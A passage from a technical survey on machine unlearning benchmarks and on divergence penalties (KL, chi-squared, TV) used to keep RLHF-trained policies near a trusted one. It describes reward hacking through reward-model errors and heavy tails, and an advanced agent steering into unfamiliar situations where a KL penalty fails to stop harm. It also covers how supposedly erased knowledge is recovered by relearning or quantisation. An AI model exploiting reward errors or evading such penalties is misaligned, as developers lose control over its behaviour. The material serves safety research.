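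Forget accuracy reached zero within 100 steps, even though the gradient started at only 0.0009. This is probably partly because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. The relative size of the two terms therefore matters more than their absolute size.

The main test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 100 questions about five historical topics, including Salem and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Singh and colleagues asked each forget question in many versions and counted it as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. The win rate compares the model's answers to ordinary requests with the original model's answers, and 0.5 means the two are equally good.

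| Method | Forget questions answered | Retain questions answered | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 2% | 47% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 45% | 0.27 |
| RMU, which alters internal representations | 12% | 59% | 0.37 |
| KL to the refusal | 1% | 51% | 0.36 |
| JensUn (JS to the refusal) | 0% | 56% | 0.48 |

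Gradient ascent gets a perfect score on the forget set, but the resulting model can't answer anything. The last two rows give the closest comparison of divergences because they share a target. Both methods produce almost complete forgetting, but JS does less damage. The learning rates and loss weights also differ between those rows, so the divergence may not explain the whole difference in damage.

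Forgetting was less complete on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. After unlearning ten people with JensUn, a different model still answered 6% of the direct questions (down from 79%) and 16% of the fill-in-the-blank ones (down from 91%). It also lost about a third of its accuracy on related knowledge.

The retrained model wouldn't reliably say "No idea" when asked about the forgotten topics, so JensUn's target behaviour differs from unlearning in the strict sense. That may be fine if the purpose is to keep dangerous facts from users, but a conspicuous refusal could be a problem if the purpose is to hide that certain data were in the training set. Some refusals also spread to neighbouring topics. Of 4,000 answers to questions about these topics, 4.2% were refusals or repeated fragments of one, and the rate was 9% near the Cod Wars, another of the forgotten topics.

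### Asking the same question in other words

Many benchmarks ask each forget question once and count how many words the reply shares, in order, with the recorded answer. Singh and colleagues show that this method can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the recorded answer is "The capital of France is Paris", then "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17, and "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. A model that still knows the answer could therefore appear to have forgotten it just by changing the word order.

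They instead had a language model judge whether each reply was correct. They asked every question in up to 15 paraphrases, with and without three unrelated questions and answers in front, and counted the fact as known if any version got a correct answer. On the historical questions, this raised measured knowledge by 31 percentage points for the original model and by 43 percentage points for a model unlearned with RMU. The table gives the results for direct questions on RWKU, where each question had nine paraphrases. The row for gradient ascent uses a low learning rate, at which the model still worked.

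| Method | Correct when asked once | Correct in at least one version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 79% |
| Gradient ascent | 41% | 69% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0% | 22% |
| DPO | 28% | 42% |
| NPO | 24% | 50% |

Gradient ascent with a retain loss appeared to unlearn perfectly when each question was asked once, but the model still retained more than a fifth of the answers. The score for negative preference optimization (NPO) doubled.

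In the same experiments, the model that moved further on the forget-set text answered more questions about it. A membership-inference score, based on how low a probability the model assigns to that text, was 218 for the original model. Gradient ascent with a retain loss raised the score to 8,260, and the resulting model answered 22% of the questions. JensUn raised the score to only 1,398, and its model answered 6%. Training JensUn at a higher learning rate lowered the score to 944 and the share of questions answered to 3%.

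Asking many times introduces its own bias, because a model that never learned a fact can still guess it. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 30 independent tries have a 26% chance of at least one success. The historical questions ask for specific names, dates and places, which keeps lucky guesses rare. But a model that refuses can't guess at all, so this test favours JensUn over a method that faithfully copies the retrained model. Testing a retrained model the same way would show how much of each score is luck. Singh and colleagues didn't have one, because their facts come from the models' original pretraining.

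### Matching the retrained model

When a retrained model is available, developers have a natural target in its loss on the forget set. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, tested whether matching that loss is enough. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from 4,000 images and then removed 200 of the images at random. They adjusted each unlearning method until the resulting model's loss on the removed images was within 10% of the retrained model's, and averaged the results over ten runs.

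| Method | Loss on removed images | Accuracy on removed images | KL from the retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 0.173 | 94.0% | 0 |
| SimNPO, a version of NPO with no reference model | 0.176 | 90.4% | 0.053 |
| NPO | 0.174 | 95.9% | 0.054 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.172 | 96.1% | 0.057 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.171 | 95.8% | 0.075 |
| IMU, gradient ascent weighted by each image's influence | 0.178 | 97.2% | 0.106 |

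The retrained model recognises 94% of images it was never trained on, because it has learned what digits look like. Successful unlearning therefore changes the model's outputs on these images very little, and a large distance on the forget set would be a sign of failure.

Models with nearly equal losses differ by a factor of two in KL and by almost seven points in accuracy. Models that differ this much can have the same loss because it is an average. If ten images each get a probability of 0.84 for the right digit, their average loss is about 0.17 and all ten are classified correctly. If one image gets 0.3 and is misclassified, while the other nine get 0.943, the average loss is about the same but only nine are correct. A low KL doesn't guarantee accuracy close to the retrained model's either, since SimNPO has the lowest KL and the accuracy farthest below the retrained model's.

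The differences were larger when the researchers removed every image of one digit. Four methods ended with losses between 4.37 and 4.40 and zero accuracy on the removed digit, but the typical gap between their raw outputs and the retrained model's varied 58-fold. SimNPO was closest because, at the settings used, its forget term had almost no effect, so it was mostly training on the retain set. The retrained model was also trained on the retain set, starting from the original weights rather than from scratch, which partly explains why SimNPO ended up close to it.

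Zhao and colleagues also derive why a push away from the forget set misses the target. Consider linear regression that minimises the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. At ρ = 0 the optimum is the retrained model. With one forgotten example, let e be the retrained model's error on it and k a measure of how far the example can move its own prediction. The error at the optimum is then

e/(1 − ρk).

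At k = 0.5, the error is twice the retrained model's when ρ = 1 and ten times as large when ρ = 1.8. At ρ = 2 there is no optimum. Any positive ρ makes the model worse on the forgotten example than a model that never saw it, unless the retrained model already predicts it perfectly. In neural networks, however, further training on the retain set alone may not remove what the model learned from the forget set, so a positive ρ may be needed.

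Benchmarks can give this overshoot better scores. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set more strongly, then move the original weights in the opposite direction. They compare this method, MOX, with others on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Word overlap with old answers | Forget quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
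| Original | 0.985 | 0.000 |
| Retrained | 0.408 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| NPO | 0.463 | 0.007 |
| DPO | 0.586 | 0.054 |
| MOX, best version | 0.441 | 0.068 |

Every method has moved most of the way from the original model to the retrained one in word overlap, but all of them are still far from the retrained model in forget quality. DPO has the most overlap but the second-best forget quality. NPO also does worse than gradient ascent here, unlike in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so its advantage seems to depend on the set-up. The benchmark treats lower overlap as better even when it falls below the retrained model's. On a smaller model, the best version of MOX had an overlap of 0.312, compared with 0.427 for the retrained model, and the table counts that as an improvement.

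### The same outputs from different weights

A model can pass a comparison with the retrained model and still contain everything it was supposed to forget. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that freezes the original model's weights and adds small modules to its last few layers to multiply selected activations by a factor between 0 and 1. On TOFU, this factor averaged 0.01 to 0.06 for forget-set inputs and about 0.8 for others.

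The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did not distinguish the resulting model from the retrained one. Competing methods matched its forgetting on the larger tasks only by ruining the model's general usefulness. On RWKU, adversarial questions recovered 5% of the knowledge, compared with 25% for the best competitor. Anyone who has a copy of the system can delete the modules and get the original model back, so the frozen weights must still hold the knowledge, although Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that it is gone and not just harder to reach. The method is therefore not enough for a company that publishes its weights, though it may be for one that keeps them private.

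The knowledge can survive even when there is no module to delete. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with an ideal result, a small language model never trained on the material to be forgotten. They then used forward KL to train students to match its outputs on text that included that material. One student started from random weights and another from a model that already had the unwanted ability, which was Korean in one experiment and a set of arithmetic operations in another.

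The researchers then fine-tuned the students on the forgotten material, using about 8 million tokens for the language experiment and 2 million for arithmetic. The student that had started from the capable model relearned quickly, even though its training had brought its outputs close to the ideal model's, so matching the outputs had suppressed the ability without removing it. The student that had started from random weights was more resistant to relearning.

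No distance between outputs, even one that takes meaning into account, can detect a difference that the outputs don't contain. Suppose an unlearned model has the same output distribution as the retrained model for every prompt. Every f-divergence and Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is then zero, however the designer chose to measure the distance between individual outputs. The models' weights can still differ, and so can their behaviour after a little more training. Relearning tests can reveal such a difference because they measure outputs after that extra training.

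Singh and colleagues ran such a test on their historical questions. They fine-tuned each unlearned model either on 200 unrelated facts or on the retain set, neither of which contains the forgotten answers. The table shows the share of forget questions that the model could answer in at least one version.

| Method | Before relearning | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
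| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL to the refusal | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Before relearning, RMU looks the worst of the four methods, and the version with KL looks almost perfect. After relearning on 200 unrelated facts, the KL version has recovered over half of the original model's knowledge, while RMU has barely changed. Doubling the number of unlearning steps made JensUn much more robust to training on the retain set but barely helped the other three.

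JensUn also resisted an attacker who had some of the forgotten material. After 1,000 steps of training on two of the five topics, the model could answer 9 of the 60 questions about the other three. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can bring back knowledge that other methods had only hidden, but it recovered nothing from the JensUn model.

These results are better evidence of removal than any score on the forget set, but they are incomplete. Fine-tuning might fail to undo the trained "No idea" response even though the knowledge is still in the model, and a different attack could then recover it. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and most of the relearning tests used one with 3 billion. The experiments also lacked a model retrained without these facts, which would have shown how quickly a model can learn them for the first time.

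## Which divergences keep a trained policy close enough to a trusted one?

A penalty for diverging from a trusted policy protects against reward errors only if it is larger than the extra reward those errors give. TV and JS are bounded, so a large enough error can outweigh a penalty based on either. KL and chi-squared penalize outputs more the rarer they are under the trusted policy, and chi-squared does so far more strongly than KL.

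### The price of leaving the reference

With a general f-divergence in place of KL, the regularised objective from the first section is

average reward − β · D_f(π‖π0).

TV is at most 1 and JS at most 0.693, so however far a policy moves from the reference policy π0, its penalty is at most β under TV and 0.693β under JS. If the reward model scores some worthless output more than β above π0's average, then under TV a policy that always gives this output has a higher reward after the penalty than π0 does, even if π0 would never produce that output.

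The table shows the penalty, in multiples of β, for moving to a nonsense string that π0 writes with probability 10⁻¹². In the last column, the policy writes the string in one answer in a hundred and otherwise behaves like π0.

| Penalty | Nonsense in every answer | Nonsense in one answer in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV | 1 | 0.01 |
| JS | 0.693 | 0.0035 |
| Forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | ∞ | 0.010 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0) | 27.6 | 0.22 |
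| χ²(π‖π0) | 10¹² | 10⁸ |

Forward KL is infinite in the middle column only because the policy no longer gives any other answer. If the policy writes nonsense in 99 answers out of 100 and follows π0 in the remaining one, the penalty is 4.6β, however unlikely the nonsense was under π0.

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the best policy, which holds for KL, JS and several other divergences:

π(y) = π0(y) · g((r(y) − λ)/β).

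Here r(y) is the reward for output y, λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and g is the inverse of f′, the slope of f. For reverse KL, f′(x) is log x + 1, so the ratio π/π0 grows exponentially with the reward. For chi-squared, f′(x) is 2(x − 1), so the ratio grows only in a straight line. (Where the line would fall below zero, the best policy gives the output zero probability.)

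Suppose the reward model gives every ordinary answer 0.5 but mistakenly gives the nonsense string 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces the string 148 times as often as π0 under KL and 3.5 times as often under chi-squared, but in both cases the string is still very rare. Under TV the policy produces only the string, and under JS it produces almost nothing else. At β = 0.01, the factor under chi-squared rises to 26. Under KL it rises to e⁵⁰, which is enough for the string to displace every other answer.

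Raising β doesn't fix the total variation (TV) penalty, because the optimal policy still moves all of an answer's probability to the best-scoring output if the answer scores more than β below it, and moves none otherwise. To block every reward error, a developer would have to set β above the largest one, and the penalty would then also block every real improvement smaller than β.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

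The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of an output's rarity, and some reward errors grow faster. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under π0, then for any reward level and any positive KL level you choose, some policy has a higher average reward and a smaller KL from π0. A heavy-tailed error is enough to make the reward heavy-tailed.

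The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all answers with rewards above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)),

where P is the probability under π0. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is t⁻³ under π0, so rewards above 10,000 have probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds 15 to the average reward and gives a KL of only 0.020. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000 also adds 15, but gives a KL of 0.0003. If the tail instead fell like e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy, raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to one in a thousand would give a KL of about 10.

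In the second case, the policy answers as π0 does 99,999 times out of 100,000, so its true value hardly changes unless true value also has a heavy tail.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues expect the reward and the KL to grow together without limit, which might allow true value to grow too. They think the failure is more likely if a developer caps the KL or keeps adjusting β to hold it at a target. Once the reward is large, a policy with a fixed KL can increase it more by making its errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

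If V and X are instead light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average true value under the best policy grows without bound as β falls to zero. This can fail if V and X are not independent. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with V between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The reward is right on average at every level of quality. But as we select answers with higher and higher rewards, their average true value tends to zero, because almost all of the highest rewards come from mediocre answers with large positive errors.

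Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal. Starling's rewards were also approximately normal for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but it was unclear whether its rewards for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

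Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence was so unlikely under the Llama model that using it in 1% of answers would give a KL of 13.35 while adding less than 0.03 to the average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and it measured the tail of the reward, which suggests but doesn't prove that the error has a similar tail.

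These results are puzzling because earlier experiments found that training against small reward models eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true value aren't independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

### Chi-squared and correlated rewards

A chi-squared penalty stops the heavy-tail trick in most cases. For any score whatever, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

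rise in the average score ≤ (standard deviation under π0) · √χ²(π‖π0).

In the example with the t⁻³ tail, chi-squared is a million at the first threshold and 100 million at the second, so the trick requires a larger chi-squared divergence as the threshold rises. If the reward's variance is infinite, however, the inequality sets no limit. With a tail of t⁻¹·⁵, neither chi-squared nor KL prevents the trick.

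Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that follows from the same inequality. They assume that the proxy reward, the one used in training, has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that π0 visits. If we measure both gains over π0 in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. To see why, split the standardised proxy into ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. By the inequality above, the average of the remainder can rise by at most √χ², and whatever is left of the proxy gain must come from the true reward.

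With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.125, which doesn't rule out a loss. The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so at ρ = 0.3 the policy has to achieve more than 95% of the largest possible proxy gain before the theorem rules out a loss. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore promise only that a developer can check whether the bound is positive, not that training will improve the true reward.

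The penalties were tested in five environments where training on the proxy alone leads to poor results on the true goal. In a traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked a motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited. The other environments are a pandemic simulation, an insulin controller, a chatbot whose "true" reward comes from a larger reward model, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes.

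The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. "Actions" means the penalty compares the policies' action distributions in each state, as in RLHF, and "occupancy" means it compares their occupancy measures.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (π0) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
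| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse in the second row. Except in the tomato grid, whether the penalty compared action distributions or occupancy measures mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. In the insulin task, a slightly lower dose at each step changes the action distribution only a little, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a gain in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent, and there chi-squared's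 lead over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

The table also overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because it uses whichever value of β gave the highest true reward. Developers use a proxy because they can't measure the true reward, so they couldn't choose β this way. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of β, which is probably more useful than a slightly higher peak reward.

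### χPO and gaps in the data

Reward errors are often largest for answers that the preference data barely cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak to keep a model away from these answers. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO scores an answer as β · log x, where x = π/π0, and χPO replaces this with β · (x + log x). This corresponds to a penalty of KL plus half of chi-squared. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation of DPO requires.

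If rewards run from 0 to R, the best policy under this penalty makes no answer more than 1 + R/β times as likely as under π0, up to a constant factor. Under KL alone, the corresponding limit is e^(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, 1 + R/β is 21 and e^(R/β) is about 485 million.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. The reference policy gives a decent answer, with reward 0.5, half the time. Another answer is also common but has reward 0. The remaining two, with rewards 1 and 0, are so rare that the data probably contain neither, so the fitted reward model may swap their rewards.

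Suppose each rare answer has probability 1/2000, β is 0.05 and the reward model has made the swap. Under KL, the best policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. Under χPO's penalty, the best policy gives it only 0.5% of the time and almost always gives the decent answer. Raising β to 0.2 under KL reduces the worthless rare answer to about 1%, but the policy then gives the common worthless answer 7.5% of the time. The drawback of χPO's caution is that if the reward model hadn't made the swap, the policy would have given the excellent answer only 0.5% of the time.

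In the general theorem, the number of preference pairs χPO needs to do nearly as well as a target policy π* grows in proportion to 1 + χ²(π*‖π0), so it is small if π0 often gives the answers that π* gives. For DPO, the number depends on the policy that the data cover worst, even if nobody wants that policy.

In a test on summarising Reddit posts, Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

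| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the standard setting in the first row is well within the margin of error. χPO does better when training runs too long or β is too small. Part of this advantage comes from the objective itself, because the same β gives a stronger penalty when it multiplies chi-squared as well as KL.

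### How much rare harm each limit allows

Safety often depends on events that the trusted policy almost never causes. Suppose π0 does harm with probability p. As in the second section, we can label every output harmful or harmless and ask for the largest harm probability h that each limit allows. For chi-squared, the condition is

(h − p)²/(p(1 − p)) ≤ χ²,

so with χ² = 1, h can be at most about p + √p.

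| Limit on the trained policy | Most harm if p = 10⁻⁶ | Most harm if p = 10⁻¹² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL ≤ 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reverse KL ≤ 1 | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| TV ≤ 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| χ² ≤ 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| π/π0 ≤ 10 for every output | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ |

The limits have different scales, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but the two columns show how much a developer gains by making the trusted policy, π0, safer. If π0 becomes a million times safer, the possible harm barely falls under TV and forward KL, roughly halves under reverse KL, falls a thousandfold under chi-squared, and falls a millionfold under a cap on the ratio.

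A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, applies such a cap directly. It ranks π0's possible outputs by reward and samples from the top tenth of π0's probability mass, in proportion to each output's probability under π0. No output can become more than ten times as likely as it was under π0, whatever errors the reward model makes. Choosing the best of ten samples from π0 has the same cap. Both methods lose a lot of reward, since an excellent answer that π0 gives once in a million attempts can appear at most once in 100,000.

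A chi-squared penalty comes close to this if rewards have a limited range. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy has a ratio of at most 1 + 1/(2β), which is 10 at β = 1/18. Suppose a faulty reward model gives 1 to every harmful output and 0 to everything else, and p is one in a million. The best policy under the chi-squared penalty then does harm once in 100,000 runs. Under a reverse KL penalty with the same β, harmful outputs become e¹⁸ times as likely relative to the rest, and the policy does harm 98.5% of the time.

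The cap on probability increases has to apply to whole responses or whole runs. If it applies only to individual tokens and allows each one's probability to rise tenfold, the probability of a 12-token harmful instruction could rise from 10⁻¹² to 1.

### When the trusted policy is itself a prediction

The guarantees in the table hold only if the reference policy, π0, rarely does harm. In practice, π0 is usually a model trained to predict what trusted people would write or do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that using such a model makes a KL penalty unreliable for a sufficiently advanced agent, even if the trusted people would never do harm.

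Their argument concerns a Bayesian predictor, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses about the trusted person. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the person would start doing something harmful in some new kind of situation. Nothing in the data rules this out, because the situation has never come up. The predictor then gives every harmful run at least a thousandth of the probability that this hypothesis gives it. A policy that follows the hypothesis exactly therefore has a KL from the predictor of at most log 1000, or 6.9, over a run of any length. This is about the same as the KL of Amini and colleagues' film-review model.

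An agent that can create unfamiliar situations can act where the predictor has little basis for assigning its actions low probability. Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind using algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple a behaviour is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor that favours simple hypotheses gives simple behaviour substantial weight, even when that behaviour is harmful. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though the systems of 2024 were too weak to show it in full.

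Other divergences help only partly. In the example, the predictor does harm in about one run in a thousand once the new situation arises. A KL limit of 1 then allows harm in 22% of runs, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows it in about 3%, and a tenfold cap allows it in 1%. To do better, a developer has to change the reference. Cohen and colleagues' theoretical proposal replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which rules out an action if the trusted person might not take it. Uncertainty about the person therefore makes the agent more cautious.

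### f-DPO and the cost of learning

A developer may also choose a divergence for other reasons, such as varied answers or stable training. In 2023, Wang and colleagues introduced f-DPO, a family of methods that replace the logarithm in DPO's score with f′(π/π0). Huang and colleagues explain that the derivation works for any differentiable f whose slope is undefined at zero. This condition includes forward and reverse KL and JS but excludes TV and plain chi-squared. Wu and colleagues credit f-DPO with showing that divergences other than reverse KL can make a model's answers more diverse.

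The slope of JS never exceeds 0.347, so in f-DPO an answer's score cannot exceed 0.347β, however likely the answer becomes. Once the preferred answer's score is near this limit, the loss can fall much further only if the rejected answer becomes less likely. Given what Razin and colleagues found about falling probabilities in DPO, this could be a weakness, though f-DPO's effect on refusals would need its own test.

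Wu and colleagues also compare how quickly a learner can find the best policy when it collects preferences as it learns. In their analysis, published in May 2026, the total shortfall after T rounds grows only with log T for every divergence their formula covers. The choice of divergence changes the constant that multiplies log T. This constant is smaller for KL plus chi-squared than for reverse KL, and at least as large for forward KL as for reverse KL. In small simulations with ten actions, adding chi-squared to KL also reduced the shortfall.

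But each divergence has its own best policy in this analysis, and the shortfall is how far the learner scores below it. A learner could therefore converge quickly on a policy that exploits the reward model.

### Diversity, and recipes without a KL penalty

Some recent training recipes drop the penalty, especially for mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. Developers presumably worry less about reward errors in such tasks. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these recipes, GRPO without KL and a variant called DAPO, with training that keeps a penalty.

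Their own method, DPH-RL, first has π0 attempt each problem eight times. On problems that π0 nearly always solves, the only training objective is a forward KL or JS term that keeps the model close to π0's correct answers. On the rest, training maximizes the reward with no divergence penalty. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries. The second and third columns give the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, on the training task and on a related one. The last column is an average over six mathematics tests, also with many attempts per problem.

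| Training | One attempt | 16 attempts | 16 attempts, related task | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (π0) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

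Every method improved accuracy on the first attempt, but training without a penalty made the model lose other ways of solving problems and much of its mathematical ability. Reverse KL did even worse on mathematics. Forward KL and JS preserved mathematical ability because they penalise the model for dropping things that π0 does.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, since DPH-RL also sorts the problems and rehearses only correct answers. When Li and colleagues applied JS to the whole training set, success over 16 attempts rose to 76.6%, above π0's, but first-attempt success fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

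A model that has to keep π0's abilities would probably also keep its refusals, if the rehearsed answers include refusals. But forward KL and JS penalize new behavior only slightly. By the table of penalties, a model could write the nonsense string in one answer out of a hundred for a penalty of about 0.01β under forward KL and even less under JS.

### Trust regions

TV can also be used to keep each training update small. Reinforcement learning on language models usually reuses a batch of responses for several updates, so the model drifts from the version that wrote them. PPO, the standard algorithm, ignores an update once the sampled token's probability ratio has moved too far from 1, typically by more than about 20%. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this rule blocks the wrong updates. If a token's probability rises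 from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks the update, though only 0.1% of the probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the update, though 19% has moved.

DPPO blocks an update if the model's estimated TV or KL from the version that wrote the responses is already above a threshold and the update would move the model further from that version. The simplest TV estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability.

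In a test on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, DPPO stayed stable and reached nearly perfect scores, while methods without its limit on divergence collapsed. The collapse came from at most 0.5% of updates, which took more than half of the probability away from a token in a badly scored answer. Blocking only those updates prevented it. DPPO also learned faster than GRPO on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

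Qi and colleagues justify DPPO with a lower bound on how much an update improves the average reward. For a response of T tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound subtracts 2T(T − 1) · TV², where TV is the largest value at any token. With 1,000 tokens and a TV of 0.001, the subtracted term is about 2, as large as the whole range of rewards. A second version uses the average TV and is tighter for long responses. The experiments are still better evidence for DPPO than either bound.

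DPPO allows a kind of update that PPO blocks and that is dangerous when harm is rare. A token that opens a harmful answer could become a hundred times as likely while TV barely changes. DPPO also measures distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, so its limit resets with each batch. With a threshold of 0.1, one batch could in principle raise the token's probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and the next could raise it to 10⁻¹. To limit the total change, a developer would still need a penalty or cap on distance from π0.

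## Can a distance be built that sees only the differences that matter?

A distance can be limited to the differences that matter, but only if the designer specifies which outputs are harmful, and a developer who can do that hardly needs a distance. Distances based on a simpler substitute, such as word changes or similarity of meaning, can still rank a harmful copy of B above a policy that always refuses.

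### Distances built from scoring functions

An integral probability metric (IPM) compares two policies by scoring their outputs. The designer chooses a class F of functions, each of which gives every output a number. The distance is the largest gap in average score over that class:

D_F(P, Q) = max |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all f in F.

If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, this distance is total variation (TV). The function with the largest gap gives 1 to every output that is more likely under P and 0 to the rest. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) prove in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that TV is the only non-trivial f-divergence that is also an IPM. Other choices of F therefore give distances that can depend on what the outputs are.

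The Wasserstein distance allows only functions that change slowly under the stated cost c. This is its Kantorovich-Rubinstein form:

W(P, Q) = max (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]), over all f with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c(x, y) for every x and y.

Every such function gives a lower bound on the distance between P and Q, and every way of moving probability to turn P into Q gives an upper bound. If the two bounds agree, they equal the distance.

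The formula requires a cost that obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose a designer sets the cost between compliance and refusal at 10, but 20 one-word edits, each with a cost of 0.1, turn one into the other. The formula then gives a distance of 2. Park and colleagues prove a related result: their skill-discovery method accepts any non-negative distance, but in effect replaces it with one that obeys the triangle inequality and is never larger.

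This form also explains why the Wasserstein distance equals TV when every change counts as a distance of 1. The allowed scores can then differ by at most 1, so adding a constant puts them between 0 and 1.

The smallest useful class contains a single function, h, which is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for harmless ones. The distance is then |h(P) − h(Q)|, the difference between P and Q in the probability of a harmful output.

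A Wasserstein distance solves the saturation problem in imitation. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, compare two distributions on parallel lines a distance θ apart. Whenever θ is above zero, TV is 1, JS is log 2 and KL is infinite, and all three drop to zero only when the lines coincide. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it falls with every step a learner takes towards its target.

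### Edit distance and padding

B gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and otherwise refuses. Suppose the cost is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one answer into another, and that B's harmful answer and its refusal are 200 tokens apart.

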